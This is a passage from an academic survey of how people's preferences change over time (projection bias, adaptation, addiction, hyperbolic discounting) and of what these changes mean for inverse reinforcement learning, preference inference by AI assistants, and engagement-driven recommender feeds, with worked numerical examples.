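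A study of coffee mugs gives another measure. People who had been given a mug wanted $6.37 on average to sell it, while people without one would pay $1.85. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39, although accurate guesses earned a reward. Putting these averages into the formula gives an α of about 0.46 for owners and 0.44 for buyers. But both groups were predicting other people's valuations, and people may predict their own more accurately.

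Projection bias also affects habits that build up slowly. Loewenstein and colleagues consider someone whose enjoyment depends on how far her consumption exceeds what she is used to. Suppose she has 12 units to spend over three periods and starts with no habit. In each later period she is used to what she consumed in the period before, and her enjoyment is the square root of the increase. Her best plan is to consume about 0.7, then 2.4, then 8.9, so that every period is an improvement. With α = 1, she thinks she will always compare her consumption with zero, so she plans to consume 4 in each period. She enjoys the first period but gets no enjoyment from the other two, because by then she is used to 4.

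People with projection bias also depart from their plans, but for a different reason than hyperbolic discounters do. Their true preferences over time are consistent, and they only mispredict their future tastes. An assistant with better forecasts could correct the mistake by the user's own standards, for example by waiting until a hungry user has eaten lunch before asking them to confirm next week's order.

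### Adapting to what is available

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which people form without noticing in response to what they can get. He distinguished them from the preferences of people who deliberately train themselves to be content with their situation, and of people who have tried the alternatives and disliked them. Adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the options widen again, whereas preferences based on experience should last.

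A simple rule captures this process, although Elster did not give a formula for it. An option loses some of its reward in each period when it is out of reach, and recovers when it is available again. Suppose a woman values city life at 10 and village life at 6, but has to live in a village, and her value for city life falls by 1 each year. After five years she values city life at 5 and says she prefers the village. If she could move back, her old ranking would return. A static model fitted to her answers in year five would classify her as a satisfied villager, and an assistant that relied on it might never mention a flat in the city.

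Adaptation also makes people happier in bad circumstances, which complicates any objection to it. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which people without kidney disease predicted that life on dialysis would rate 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Patients on dialysis rated their own lives at 0.56. Loewenstein and colleagues think such gaps arise largely because healthy people underestimate how well they would adapt. One reason they give is that prompting people to think about adaptation can narrow the gap. But the patients' higher rating doesn't show that they have lost less than healthy people suppose. Some may have stopped wanting things that dialysis rules out, and we can't tell from a rating of present life whether this happened or they found other things to enjoy.

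People even adapt to their own choices. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people who chose between options came to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. If an assistant pushes an undecided user towards one option, she may therefore like it afterwards, but her liking it is poor evidence that it was what she wanted.

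### Experiences that cannot be valued beforehand

Someone who has never tasted durian can't learn from a description what it tastes like. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience that provides this kind of knowledge epistemically transformative. Tasting a fruit mostly adds knowledge, but having a first child can also be personally transformative, meaning that it changes what the parent cares about. Paul argues that a person can't decide whether to have a child by imagining how the outcome would feel and assigning it a value, because she lacks the experience she would need to imagine it, and having the child would change the standard she uses to value it.

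A natural reply is to ask people who have already become parents. Suppose a woman values her life without children at 6. Of parents who resemble her, 70% rate their lives at 8 and 30% at 3. The expected value of having a child is then 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5, slightly above 6. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has defended this general approach, in which a person treats her future utilities as another thing she is uncertain about.

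The calculation predicts how she would rate her life as a parent, but it doesn't give her a reason to adopt that rating. She may care about her work in a way that many of those contented parents no longer do, and by her present standard their lives might average 4. Paul suggests that a person facing such a choice can instead decide whether she wants to discover who she would become. Wanting to find out is a real reason, but it will not help a woman who is both curious about parenthood and attached to her present values.

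### A model with several reward functions

Carroll and colleagues put all these kinds of change into one formal model, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. It has five parts:

$$M=\langle \mathcal S,\Theta,\mathcal A,\mathcal T,\{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle$$

The states S and actions A are those of an ordinary Markov decision process. Θ is a set of cognitive states, where a cognitive state θ covers everything about the person that affects how she evaluates what happens, such as her values, beliefs and mood. For each θ there is a reward function R_θ, which scores every action in every situation as she would score it in that cognitive state. The transition rule

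$$\mathcal T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

gives the probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state together. Because it depends on the action a_t, an AI system can change what the person wants as well as what she gets. In the earlier examples, θ would be the smoker's stock, a diner's hunger, or the list of places where the villager can live.

One of their examples is an AI personal trainer. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. The trainer can nudge her to work out, after which she is energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired or lets her become tired again. When she is tired, she scores doing nothing at 10 and a nudge at −100. When she is energised, she scores doing nothing at −100 and a nudge at 100, even for moments when she would be tired and would not want one. Suppose she starts out tired and the trainer acts three times:

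| | Scored by tired Diana | Scored by energised Diana | Each step scored by Diana as she is then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never nudge | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always nudge | −300 | 300 | 100 |

Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. If tired Diana and energised Diana agreed on the best policy, the trainer could follow it without choosing between them.

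Building such a model for real users requires estimating the reward functions and the transition rule. Carroll and colleagues suggest pooling data across people. If different people can share a cognitive state, and if states change by the same rule in everyone, an engineer can learn each state's reward function from the people in it and learn the rule from records of how people move between states. A common rule is a strong assumption, because Becker and Murphy point out that liquor, gambling and even jogging are addictive for some people and not for others. Θ would have to include whatever makes these people differ.

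### Stable tastes over a larger state

Stigler and Becker argued that economists should never explain behavior by changes in tastes. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. Whenever tastes seem to change, they wanted economists to look for a change in incomes or prices, including implicit prices that are not posted anywhere.

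Stigler and Becker redefine what people want. In their account, a household wants music appreciation or euphoria, which it produces by combining purchases, such as concert tickets or heroin, with time and skill. Someone who listens to a lot of good music gets better at appreciating it, so each unit of appreciation takes her less time to produce, and she consumes more of it even though her taste for it hasn't changed.

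Heroin works the other way, because past use makes euphoria harder to produce. Suppose a user needs 10 doses for 10 units of euphoria. After a year each dose yields half as much, so he has to buy two doses for each unit. If he cuts back only to 8 units, he needs 16 doses. He appears to have a growing taste for heroin, although he is getting less euphoria and spending more on it.

This approach is more useful for prediction than saying that tastes changed, because the modeller has to name a quantity that changes, say what changes it, and accept the predictions that follow. Stigler and Becker predict that a lasting change in society will alter the behaviour of the young more than that of the old, even if both have the same tastes, because the old have skills suited to the earlier conditions and fewer years to benefit from new skills. A theory in which tastes simply change would fit the opposite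 pattern equally well.

Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove directly that tastes are stable and the same for everyone, and they defend the thesis by its usefulness. Their strict version also excludes discounting, since a preference for earlier utility would itself be a taste that shifts with the date. Becker dropped that restriction in his addiction model with Murphy. The claim that tastes are the same for everyone has held up less well than the claim that they are stable. A 2014 experiment that borrowed their paper's title, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, used their framework and found considerable differences between individuals in preferences such as willingness to take risks.

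### When a fixed ranking fits changing tastes

A fixed utility function can fit someone's purchases even when her tastes changed. *A Note on the Recoverability and Uniqueness of Changing Tastes* (Donaldson and Selden, 1981) gives an example with three periods. Suppose a woman has $100 and her first-period utility is $c_1^{0.4}c_2^{0.4}c_3^{0.2}$, so she wants to spend 40% of her money in the first period, 40% in the second and 20% in the third, whatever the prices. She spends $40 and plans to spend another $40 in the second period. By then her utility has become $c_2^{0.5}c_3^{0.5}$, so she splits the remaining $60 equally between the last two periods. She would have made the same purchases if her utility had been $c_1^{0.4}c_2^{0.3}c_3^{0.3}$ throughout.

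Her spending is $40, $30 and $30. A woman with the unchanging utility $c_1^{0.4}c_2^{0.3}c_3^{0.3}$ would spend the same amounts as her at any prices and income. The first woman would also spend the same amounts with or without foresight, so her purchases don't reveal whether she is naive or sophisticated. Donaldson and Selden conclude that researchers cannot use demand data to confirm or refute a change of taste unless they restrict the kinds of preference a person might have. A record of her plans would help, because in the first period she would have said she was going to spend $40 in the second, whereas the woman with fixed tastes would have said $30.

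The example relies on a special case in which prices never affect the share of money she spends in each period. In *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Selden and Wei give other conditions under which an unchanging utility function fits a plan made with changing tastes, and derive tests that researchers can apply to purchases.

In other cases, no fixed ranking of outcomes can describe a person's preferences. The economist Peter Hammond showed this in *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976) with the example of a potential addict who can abstain, try a drug and then stop, or try it and carry on. At the start, the potential addict would most like to try it and stop, and would least like to try it and carry on. After trying it, he prefers carrying on to stopping.

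If he is naive, he tries the drug and carries on, but he would have abstained if stopping had been impossible from the outset, because at the start he prefers abstaining to carrying on. If he is sophisticated, he foresees that he would carry on, so he abstains, but he would have tried the drug and stopped if a clinic had made carrying on impossible. In both cases, removing an option that he doesn't end up with changes what he does. This would never happen if he had a fixed ranking of the three outcomes, because he would still choose the top one after a lower-ranked one was removed. Coherent choice, in Hammond's sense, is roughly choice that such a ranking could explain.

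A modeller can still keep the fixed ranking by describing the outcomes in more detail, so that abstaining when relapse was possible counts as a different outcome from abstaining when it was not. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) takes a similar approach but restricts it. It starts from a person's ranking of whole decision problems and gives conditions under which that ranking identifies Strotz's consistent planner. The sophisticated addict, for instance, would rather face the problem with the clinic than the one without it. Without such conditions, a modeller could fit any behaviour by adding detail to the outcomes, and the model would make no predictions.

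### Which reward function judges the outcome

The designer of Diana's trainer could do the equivalent by treating her mood as part of the situation and scoring each combination of mood and action. The obvious choice is −100 when she is tired and 100 when she is energised, whether the trainer nudges her or does nothing. Those scores reproduce the last column of the table, and the trainer nudges her every time.

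The designer has therefore chosen to score each moment according to Diana's mood at that moment. They could equally have scored a nudge at −100 whatever her mood, as tired Diana would, or at 100 whatever her mood, as energised Diana would. All three are proper static models, and all fit Diana's behaviour in each mood. The merged model also has only one score for nudging her when she is tired, although she has a different opinion of it in each mood. Carroll and colleagues think the missing opinion can matter a great deal, as when someone who is not being manipulated considers a future in which she is manipulated and happy.

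Becker and Murphy make the same decision in their model. They measure a smoker's lifetime welfare by adding up her utility at each moment, given her stock at that moment, discounted back to the start. Stigler and Becker even say that a heroin user who correctly foresaw the consequences is better off than if someone had kept the drug from him. That follows if the total is the right measure of his welfare. Someone who thinks his welfare should be judged by the preferences he had before the first dose would need a different measure, even if the model predicted every dose correctly.

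Adding scores across moods also requires a common scale. If Diana's scores when energised were all a tenth as large, she would still rank the policies the same way in that mood. But three nudges would now total −100 + 10 + 10 = −80, and the trainer would do better to leave her alone. Choices she makes using one mood's scores can't show how large those scores are compared with the other mood's. Her choices about which mood to be in might show this, but she would make those choices in one mood or the other.

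Carroll and colleagues also describe Bob, who doesn't want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows them anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and is glad it did. The actions, scores and transitions match those in Diana's case exactly, so any rule based only on these must treat the two cases alike. Someone who approves of the trainer but objects to the recommender is relying on something the model leaves out, such as whether the person would endorse how the change came about.

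## Inferring preferences when the discount function is unknown

An assistant that learns from someone's behaviour can see what she does but not how she weighs delay. Inferring her rewards from her actions, known as inverse reinforcement learning, requires an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. Most methods assume exponential discounting. In Skalse and Abate's gym example, a membership costs 1, exercise costs 16 and brings a benefit of 30 one step later, and going home is worth 0. If a reward t steps away is weighted by 1/(1+t), the naive agent buys a membership and goes home, and the sophisticated agent never buys one.

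Let m, e and b be the rewards of buying, exercising and enjoying the benefit. If an observer assumes that the naive agent is following the best plan for some constant discount factor γ, its two actions imply

$$e+\gamma b\le 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad m+\gamma\max(0,\;e+\gamma b)\ge 0$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the agent went home when it could have exercised. The maximum on the right is therefore zero, so m ≥ 0. The observer concludes that the agent likes having a membership, or at least doesn't mind paying for one, although m is −1. No value of γ avoids this mistake. An assistant that made this mistake might renew the membership for years and never suggest a visit.

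The sophisticated agent's refusal to buy implies only that

$$m+\gamma\max(0,\;e+\gamma b)\le 0$$

Suppose the observer knows the fee and the effort, so that m = −1 and e = −16, and assumes γ = 0.9. Then b can be at most about 19. The observer concludes that the agent doesn't benefit enough from exercise to justify the fee and effort, although b is really 30. An exponential discounter with b = 30 would value joining and exercising at 8.9.

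An observer who is free to choose γ can explain the refusal with the true rewards, because staying away is the best plan for any γ below about 0.59. But the observer is then wrong about the agent's patience. An agent with γ = 0.55 would give up 45% of a reward to have it in ten steps rather than eleven, while the real agent would give up about 8%.

### Patience and taste in the same choice

Economists ran into this ambiguity in models of repeated choice. John Rust, known for a study of when a bus depot replaced its engines, showed in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes* (1994) that choices alone don't separate the discount factor from the rewards. Suppose a gym member who has reached the door exercises 27% of the time, and the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality with λ = 1. The 27% determines only the total value of exercising compared with going home, which must be −1.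 If the benefit is 30, each of these people would behave that way:

| Weight on the next period | Cost of exercise |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 7 |

She may hate exercise and care a lot about tomorrow, or mind it only a little and hardly care about tomorrow. Watching her for longer makes the 27% estimate more precise, but all three rows still fit it. They also forecast her attendance equally well until something changes. If the gym adds a bonus worth 5 that she receives in the next period, exercising becomes more attractive by 4.5 in the top row and by 1 in the bottom row.

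Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar's *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002) shows what a researcher must assume to infer rewards from choices. If the researcher fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the random part of people's choices and the value of one reference option, the choices determine the other rewards. Estimating the discount factor as well requires something that changes the future but not today's rewards. Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord's *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2020) puts this condition in a form that researchers can check more easily, by comparing situations that have the same reward today but lead to different futures.

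Suppose a woman decides today whether to buy a pass for tomorrow's class, and tomorrow she decides whether to go. Some classes have a popular teacher, and she knows who is teaching when she buys. The price is always the same. With a pass, she goes to 90% of the popular teacher's classes and 50% of the others. Economists usually treat the randomness in such choices as small daily changes in taste that the observer can't see. In the standard version of this model, with λ = 1 and skipping worth 0, the value of having the pass tomorrow is −ln(share of classes she skips), apart from a constant. That gives 2.30 for the popular teacher and 0.69 for the others, a gap of 1.61.

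If she buys the pass 80% of the time when the popular teacher is on and 50% of the time otherwise, her log odds of buying are 1.39 and 0. Today is the same in both cases, so the difference of 1.39 must be γ times the gap in tomorrow's value, which is 1.61. Hence γ = 1.39/1.61, or about 0.86.

This calculation fails if the teacher changes today too, for instance because she enjoys looking forward to the class. In longer problems, the future values depend on γ, and Abbring and Daljord show that more than one discount factor can then fit the data.

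To model a present-biased person, a researcher has to estimate two numbers, β and δ. An extra benefit tomorrow gets the weight βδ, and the same benefit the day after gets βδ², so a researcher who can vary the two benefits separately can work out both numbers. This is harder with real choices, because the value of tomorrow's options depends on what the person expects to do with them. In *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2015), Hanming Fang and Yang Wang studied women's decisions about mammograms and claimed that comparisons of this kind generally identify β, δ and the person's degree of naivety. Abbring and Daljord replied that the proof doesn't work, because its definition of "generically identified" would include models that no data could identify. In a working paper with Fedor Iskhakov, they found that such comparisons usually identify β and δ for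 a sophisticated person. But the estimates tend to be imprecise, because the comparisons make little use of preference reversals, which are the clearest sign of present bias.

### Estimating the discount function itself

Estimating a discount function is easier when the researcher knows the rewards, as in experiments that offer people dated payments. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, extend this approach to tasks in which each action affects later ones. They record the moments when someone switches from one action to another. They then look for the discount parameters that make the two actions' values as close as possible at every recorded switch, since the actions must be equally good at that moment.

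Schultheis and colleagues simulated two tasks. In one, a saver can spend her income or invest it, and the task may end at any time. The risk of its ending is constant but unknown to her, so she starts by spending and switches to investing once the task has lasted long enough to suggest that the risk is low. They added noise to the switching times and checked how well different parameters explained them. The error was smallest near the true parameters.

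Schultheis and colleagues call the saver's switch a preference reversal, but she intended it from the start and, like the person in Sozou's argument, keeps her plans. Their method would need a different planner to infer the preferences of someone who applies the same discount curve afresh each day. They had not yet tested the method on people.

Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, consider an automated adviser that has to learn both an investor's utility and her discounting. They give conditions under which her decisions determine both, for discount functions of almost any shape. The adviser has to know how much she would consume and how much she would hold in stocks at every date and level of wealth. Uncertain returns seem to help, since Cao and colleagues cite an older result that infinitely many utility functions fit the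 same pattern of consumption when returns are certain. Their investor attaches her discount weights to calendar dates, such as the years when her children are at college, so she doesn't reverse her plans. The learning algorithm they tested assumes exponential discounting.

### A search over tastes, beliefs and planning types

Evans and colleagues don't assume that they know the rewards or that people keep their plans. They describe a possible agent by five things: what it believes about the world, how much it values each outcome, how steeply it discounts, how noisy its choices are, and its planning type. The type records whether it discounts at all and, if so, whether it is naive or sophisticated. Writing θ for one such combination, the method has three steps:

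1. Give every θ a prior probability. Evans and colleagues spread it evenly over a limited range for each component.
2. Simulate the planning of an agent with that θ, and calculate the probability that it would take the observed actions.
3. Multiply the two and rescale, so that the probabilities of all the combinations add up to 1.

$$P(\theta\mid \text{actions})\;\propto\;P(\text{actions}\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)$$

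A small version of the calculation compares four candidate models of a person who buys the gym membership and goes home. Each has a prior probability of 25% and uses the Boltzmann rule with λ = 1. In three of them, the person has the true rewards. In the fourth, the person is an exponential discounter who values the membership itself at 1 and gets a benefit of only 16.7 from exercise.

| Candidate | Chance of buying | Chance of then going home | Probability afterwards |
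|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (γ = 0.9), true rewards | over 99.9% | 0.002% | close to 0 |
| Exponential (γ = 0.9), enjoys the membership | 73% | 73% | 42% |
| Naive hyperbolic, true rewards | 73% | 73% | 42% |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic, true rewards | 27% | 73% | 16% |

The calculation nearly rules out a patient exponential discounter with the true rewards. But the person who enjoys the membership and the naive person who wants to exercise are equally likely, and observing the same two choices a thousand times would not change that.

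Evans and colleagues tested their method on drawings of an agent walking through a small town, including the two routes to the vegetarian café from the earlier example. On the shorter route, the agent stops for doughnuts even though an identical shop was closer to its starting point, which makes little sense whichever food it prefers. If the agent knows the town, the method leaves two explanations, very noisy choices or naive planning. A naive agent must prefer the café to the doughnuts enough to set out for it, but not enough to walk past the doughnut shop.

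An agent that takes the longer route may be a sophisticated planner avoiding temptation. But the route also passes a closed noodle shop, and if the agent might not have known the shop was closed, it may have taken the route because it wanted noodles.

In the most informative case, the agent takes three walks, ending up with doughnuts on two and taking the long way to the café on the third. A method that assumes no time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' method gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, and a higher one if the prior puts less weight on very noisy choices.

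Evans and colleagues then asked people to judge the same walks. Of 50 people who saw the three walks, 54% thought the agent preferred the café. The paper calls this a majority, but the margin of error is 7 points, so the result is consistent with an even split. The other results are stronger. 120 people who had already seen the agent go to the café twice, and so had evidence that it liked the food there, rated temptation as the most plausible explanation of either new walk. Another 71 people, who had no such background and wrote their own explanations, mostly mentioned mistaken beliefs or a liking for one particular shop. The method also ranked these explanations above time inconsistency, because a naive or sophisticated agent would take these routes only if its values fell within a narrow range.

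The drawings had no true preferences behind them against which to check the method's inferences, so agreement with human judges shows only that its inferences about temptation are roughly like people's. Evans and colleagues themselves want a better standard than human judgement.

### What unlimited data leaves open

Skalse and Abate prove that an observer may not know enough about a person's rewards to plan well for her, even if the observer has an unlimited record of what she does and knows her discount function, her planning type and how noisy her choices are.

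Their proof concerns the score that a person gives each action in a given situation, which includes the later rewards she expects, discounted in her own way. Under the Boltzmann rule, her choices depend only on the differences between these scores. If a change in her rewards lowers the scores of all the actions open to her in a situation by the same amount, her behaviour there doesn't change. Skalse and Abate show that for naive and sophisticated planners this is the only ambiguity. Two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when, in every situation s and for every action a,

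$$Q_2(s,a)=Q_1(s,a)-\Phi(s)$$

where Q is the score and Φ(s) can be any number that depends only on the situation. (Naive and sophisticated planners calculate Q differently, so the same person's rewards are ambiguous in different ways depending on her type.)

In the gym example, the altered rewards below add 12 to the reward for buying the membership and subtract 24 from the reward for each of the two actions available afterwards.

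| | True rewards | Altered rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Go home without buying | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the membership | −1 | 11 |
| Go home after buying | 0 | −24 |
| Exercise | −16 | −40 |
| Enjoy the benefit | 30 | 30 |

A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 gives half weight to the next step, so at the start the changes cancel: 12 − 24/2 = 0. Once it has bought the membership, it loses 24 whatever it does. It therefore behaves identically under both sets of rewards, down to the probability of each slip. But an assistant that plans for this person with γ = 0.9, to avoid repeating her reversals, should act differently under the two. Under the true rewards, joining and exercising is worth 8.9, so the assistant should sign her up. Under the altered rewards, it is worth 11 − 36 + 24.3 = −0.7, so the assistant should keep her at home.

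The same construction works in almost any environment where the person's actions affect where she ends up, as long as the two discount functions differ in d(1)/d(0), the share of a reward's value that remains after the first step of delay. In the example, this ratio is 0.5 for the person and 0.9 for the assistant. An assistant with γ = 0.5 would avoid this problem but could still face it at longer delays, because at two steps the person's weight is 1/3 and its own is 1/4. Skalse and Abate prove that unless the two functions agree at every delay that can occur, there is some environment in which the rewards are too ambiguous to determine what someone with the other discount function would do.

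The problem is not specific to hyperbolic discounting, since the theorem also covers a person who discounts at γ = 0.5 and an assistant that plans for her at γ = 0.9. An assistant that used her discount weights and planning type, in the environment where it had observed her, would avoid the problem but would also reproduce any preference reversals she showed.

The altered rewards are strange, since going home carries a penalty of 24 after she has bought a membership and none before. An observer who assumes that going home is worth the same in both cases can rule them out. Skalse and Abate allow every action in every situation to have its own reward, and they consider one environment at a time. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work showing that, for an exponential discounter with a known discount rate, observing the same person in two suitable environments is enough to determine her rewards.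 The theorems therefore give good reason to distrust a reward function learned in a single environment, but they don't show that the ambiguity would remain if the observer had more varied observations and made reasonable assumptions about what people value.

Skalse and Abate's theorems also apply only to episodes that must end within a fixed number of steps, such as one visit to the gym, and not to tasks without an end, such as a gym membership that renews indefinitely. In an endless task, total reward could be infinite because hyperbolic weights fall so slowly that their sum (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) has no limit.

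### Bias or preference

All these methods start with a short list of ways a person might plan. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without such a list. They define a planner p as any rule that turns a reward function R into a policy, so a person's behaviour is π = p(R). An observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R.

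Any reward function fits any behaviour π, because a planner can ignore its rewards and always produce π. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof is trivial, as they say, but the ambiguity it shows is worse than in the gym table. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, since every reward function can still be paired with a planner that produces whatever the person does there. An assistant that picks a reward function because it fits the behaviour, and acts on it, can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

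A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards, and argue that this favours the wrong answers. For the gym-goer who buys and goes home, these pairs are all simple:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- She looks no further than the present step, and gets a reward of 1 for whatever she happens to do.
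- She wants the opposite of what a naive planner with the true rewards wants, and plans as badly for it as that planner plans well.

Given a program that describes her behaviour, the first two need only a few extra lines. The last needs little more than two minus signs added to the sensible explanation, so it is about as simple as that explanation but reverses everything she wants. (The argument is partly informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and an artificial language could make the sensible answer the shortest.)

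A forum post on the same result, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares this with two scientific theories that make identical predictions. A scientist can use either, and it makes no practical difference which one is right. But the gym-goer has a great deal at stake in whether her assistant thinks she wants to exercise or to waste her money.

Hardly anyone would take the reversed explanation seriously. People often agree about which of a friend's choices were mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann think this shows that people share assumptions about rationality that they didn't get from observing behaviour. An assistant would need such assumptions too. Evans and colleagues assume that every agent they consider is more likely to choose an action the more it values the result. If their list of possibilities included an agent that chose the worst option, the three walks would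 be equally good evidence that the person dislikes the café. A designer therefore has to build some view about human mistakes into the system, and can only partly justify that view by how well it predicts behaviour.

Even the choice between sensible views can matter. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* explains temptation without hyperbolic discounting. A fast system values a doughnut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, and a slow system values them at −1 and 1. The slow system makes the decision, but it incurs a penalty of ψ for each unit of reward that the fast system loses. For a snack now, the person picks kale if 1 − ψ is at least −1, which means ψ is at most 2. If the fast system discounts at 0.6 and the slow one at 0.99, the limit for tomorrow's snack is 2 × 0.99/0.6 = 3.3. Someone with ψ = 3 therefore eats a doughnut today and orders kale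 for tomorrow.

In a simulated grid with one doughnut and one smoothie, standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred that people with a fast and a slow decision system like doughnuts, because they ate the doughnut whenever they started close to it. It made this error despite having plenty of data and the correct discount rates. A version with the correct two-system planner inferred that only the fast system liked doughnuts. Slightly wrong planners had mixed results. These were tested with two variants, one in which the fast system ignores what the slow system will do later and one in which it foresees it. A method built for the variant with foresight still ranked the foods correctly when applied to people without it, but a method built for the variant without foresight repeated the standard method's error when applied to people with it.

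According to the paper, the two-system model has an advantage over hyperbolic models because it gives a person a single standard of welfare. This holds only if the slow system's rewards are the person's true rewards, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that no behaviour can establish this kind of assumption.

### How a bias can make choices more informative

A person who reverses her plans may seem to be a worse source of information about what she wants than someone who carries them out. If the observer knows how she plans, she can be a better one. Suppose the observer knows that the membership costs 1 and exercise costs 16, and wants to estimate the benefit b. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 who buys and exercises shows only that b is at least 19. A naive hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 who buys and goes home shows two things:

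- buying looked worthwhile at the start: −1 − 16/2 + b/3 ≥ 0, so b ≥ 27
- exercising didn't look worthwhile at the door: −16 + b/2 ≤ 0, so b ≤ 32

Her failure to exercise places the benefit between 27 and 32, close to the true value of 30.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, show that an observer who knows a person's bias can often infer that person's rewards better than if the person were perfectly rational. They simulated people with various biases in small random environments, had the observer infer the rewards from up to 30 steps of behaviour, and compared the results with those for a perfectly rational person. Every bias they tried, except a distorted perception of gains and losses, gave better inferences than perfect rationality at some strength of the bias.

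In another simulation, a driver had one of four possible reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two other cars, whatever the reward function, so an observer could only guess among the four. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. After seeing how the three-step driver behaved, the observer gave the true reward function a probability of roughly 50%, up from 25%.

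If the observer has the wrong model, it loses this advantage and its inferences can become much worse. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated biased people as noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. Knowing the kind of bias, but not its strength, often gave better results than assuming noise. In one test with a driver-like agent, the observer mistook a short planning horizon for a low discount factor, or the reverse, and still did better than by assuming noise.

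Even so, knowing only the kind of bias leaves a lot open at the gym. If the observer knows that the woman is a naive hyperbolic discounter but not how steeply she discounts, her two choices allow many combinations:

| k per step | Possible benefit |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 to 24 |
| 1 | 27 to 32 |
| 2 | 31.7 to 48 |

Chan and colleagues worked only with simulated people, and their version of hyperbolic discounting shrinks future rewards according to size rather than delay, so their results for it don't apply directly to the gym example. The results also don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. A bias is informative to an observer who already knows what it is, but the observer can't learn that from the choices alone.

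### Evidence beyond everyday choices

The person who enjoys her membership and the naive person who wants to exercise are tied because the observer has seen each of them choose only at the last moment. Suppose the observer also asks her, one step ahead, to choose between a gym session she can't cancel and going home. For a hyperbolic discounter with the true rewards, the session is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2, and she books it 88% of the time. For the person who enjoys the membership, it is worth −0.9, and she books it 29% of the time. A single booking raises the probability that she has the true rewards from 58% to 81%.

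An observer can't tell from a booking whether she is naive or sophisticated, but might be able to tell from what she would pay at the start for a guarantee that she will exercise. Only a sophisticated person would pay anything. If the observer knows that k = 1 and finds the highest price P she would accept, the benefit can be calculated exactly, as b = 27 + 3P, instead of as a range. A refusal to pay is as hard to interpret as a refusal of the locked savings accounts in the Philippines.

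Regret could help an observer infer preferences when there is no earlier choice to examine. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict every cigarette without identifying what she values, while asking her would at least reveal the conflict. But a discount function only covers future rewards, so it doesn't predict how she will judge yesterday's cigarette. To use her regret, the observer must also assume, for instance, that she judges a past day much as she would judge a distant future one. She may also express regret because her doctor is the one asking. By Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, her answer is more behaviour that needs interpreting. Still, assuming that people are mostly sincere about their regrets is weaker than assuming that they never act against their own plans, and an assistant can compare what she says with what she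 books in advance. Logs from online platforms contain little evidence of this kind, because they mostly record what people chose for immediate use.

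## Learning from engagement and feedback with a static model

Most online platforms learn from logs of this kind. A platform predicts which posts or videos a person will click, watch or reply to, shows her those, and treats her engagement with them as a measure of what she wants. Chatbot developers use people's ratings of single replies in much the same way. Both methods assume that a person's preferences are fixed and that everything she does reflects them. These assumptions can fail because people do things they would rather not do and answer the same question differently a week later.

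### A feed with two selves in control

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, and show how it can still fail to do so.

Suppose a woman is watching short videos. After each one, there is a probability p that her impulsive self wants another, in which case she watches the next without considering whether to leave. Otherwise her deliberate self decides. Each video is worth v to the deliberate self on average until she has had enough, and after each video there is a probability q that she still wants more. Watching a video also costs her W, the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing. On average, she wants to watch 1/(1 − q) videos and then watches another p/(1 − p) that are worth nothing to her. The average value S and length T of a visit are therefore

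$$S=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Her deliberate self foresees all this, and doesn't open the app if S is negative. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, her visits look like this:

| p | Videos per visit | Value of the visit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

As the videos get harder to stop watching, her visits get longer but are worth less to her. Just above p = 0.9, she stops using the app. A platform that judged its changes by the length of her visits would count each change as a success until she left.

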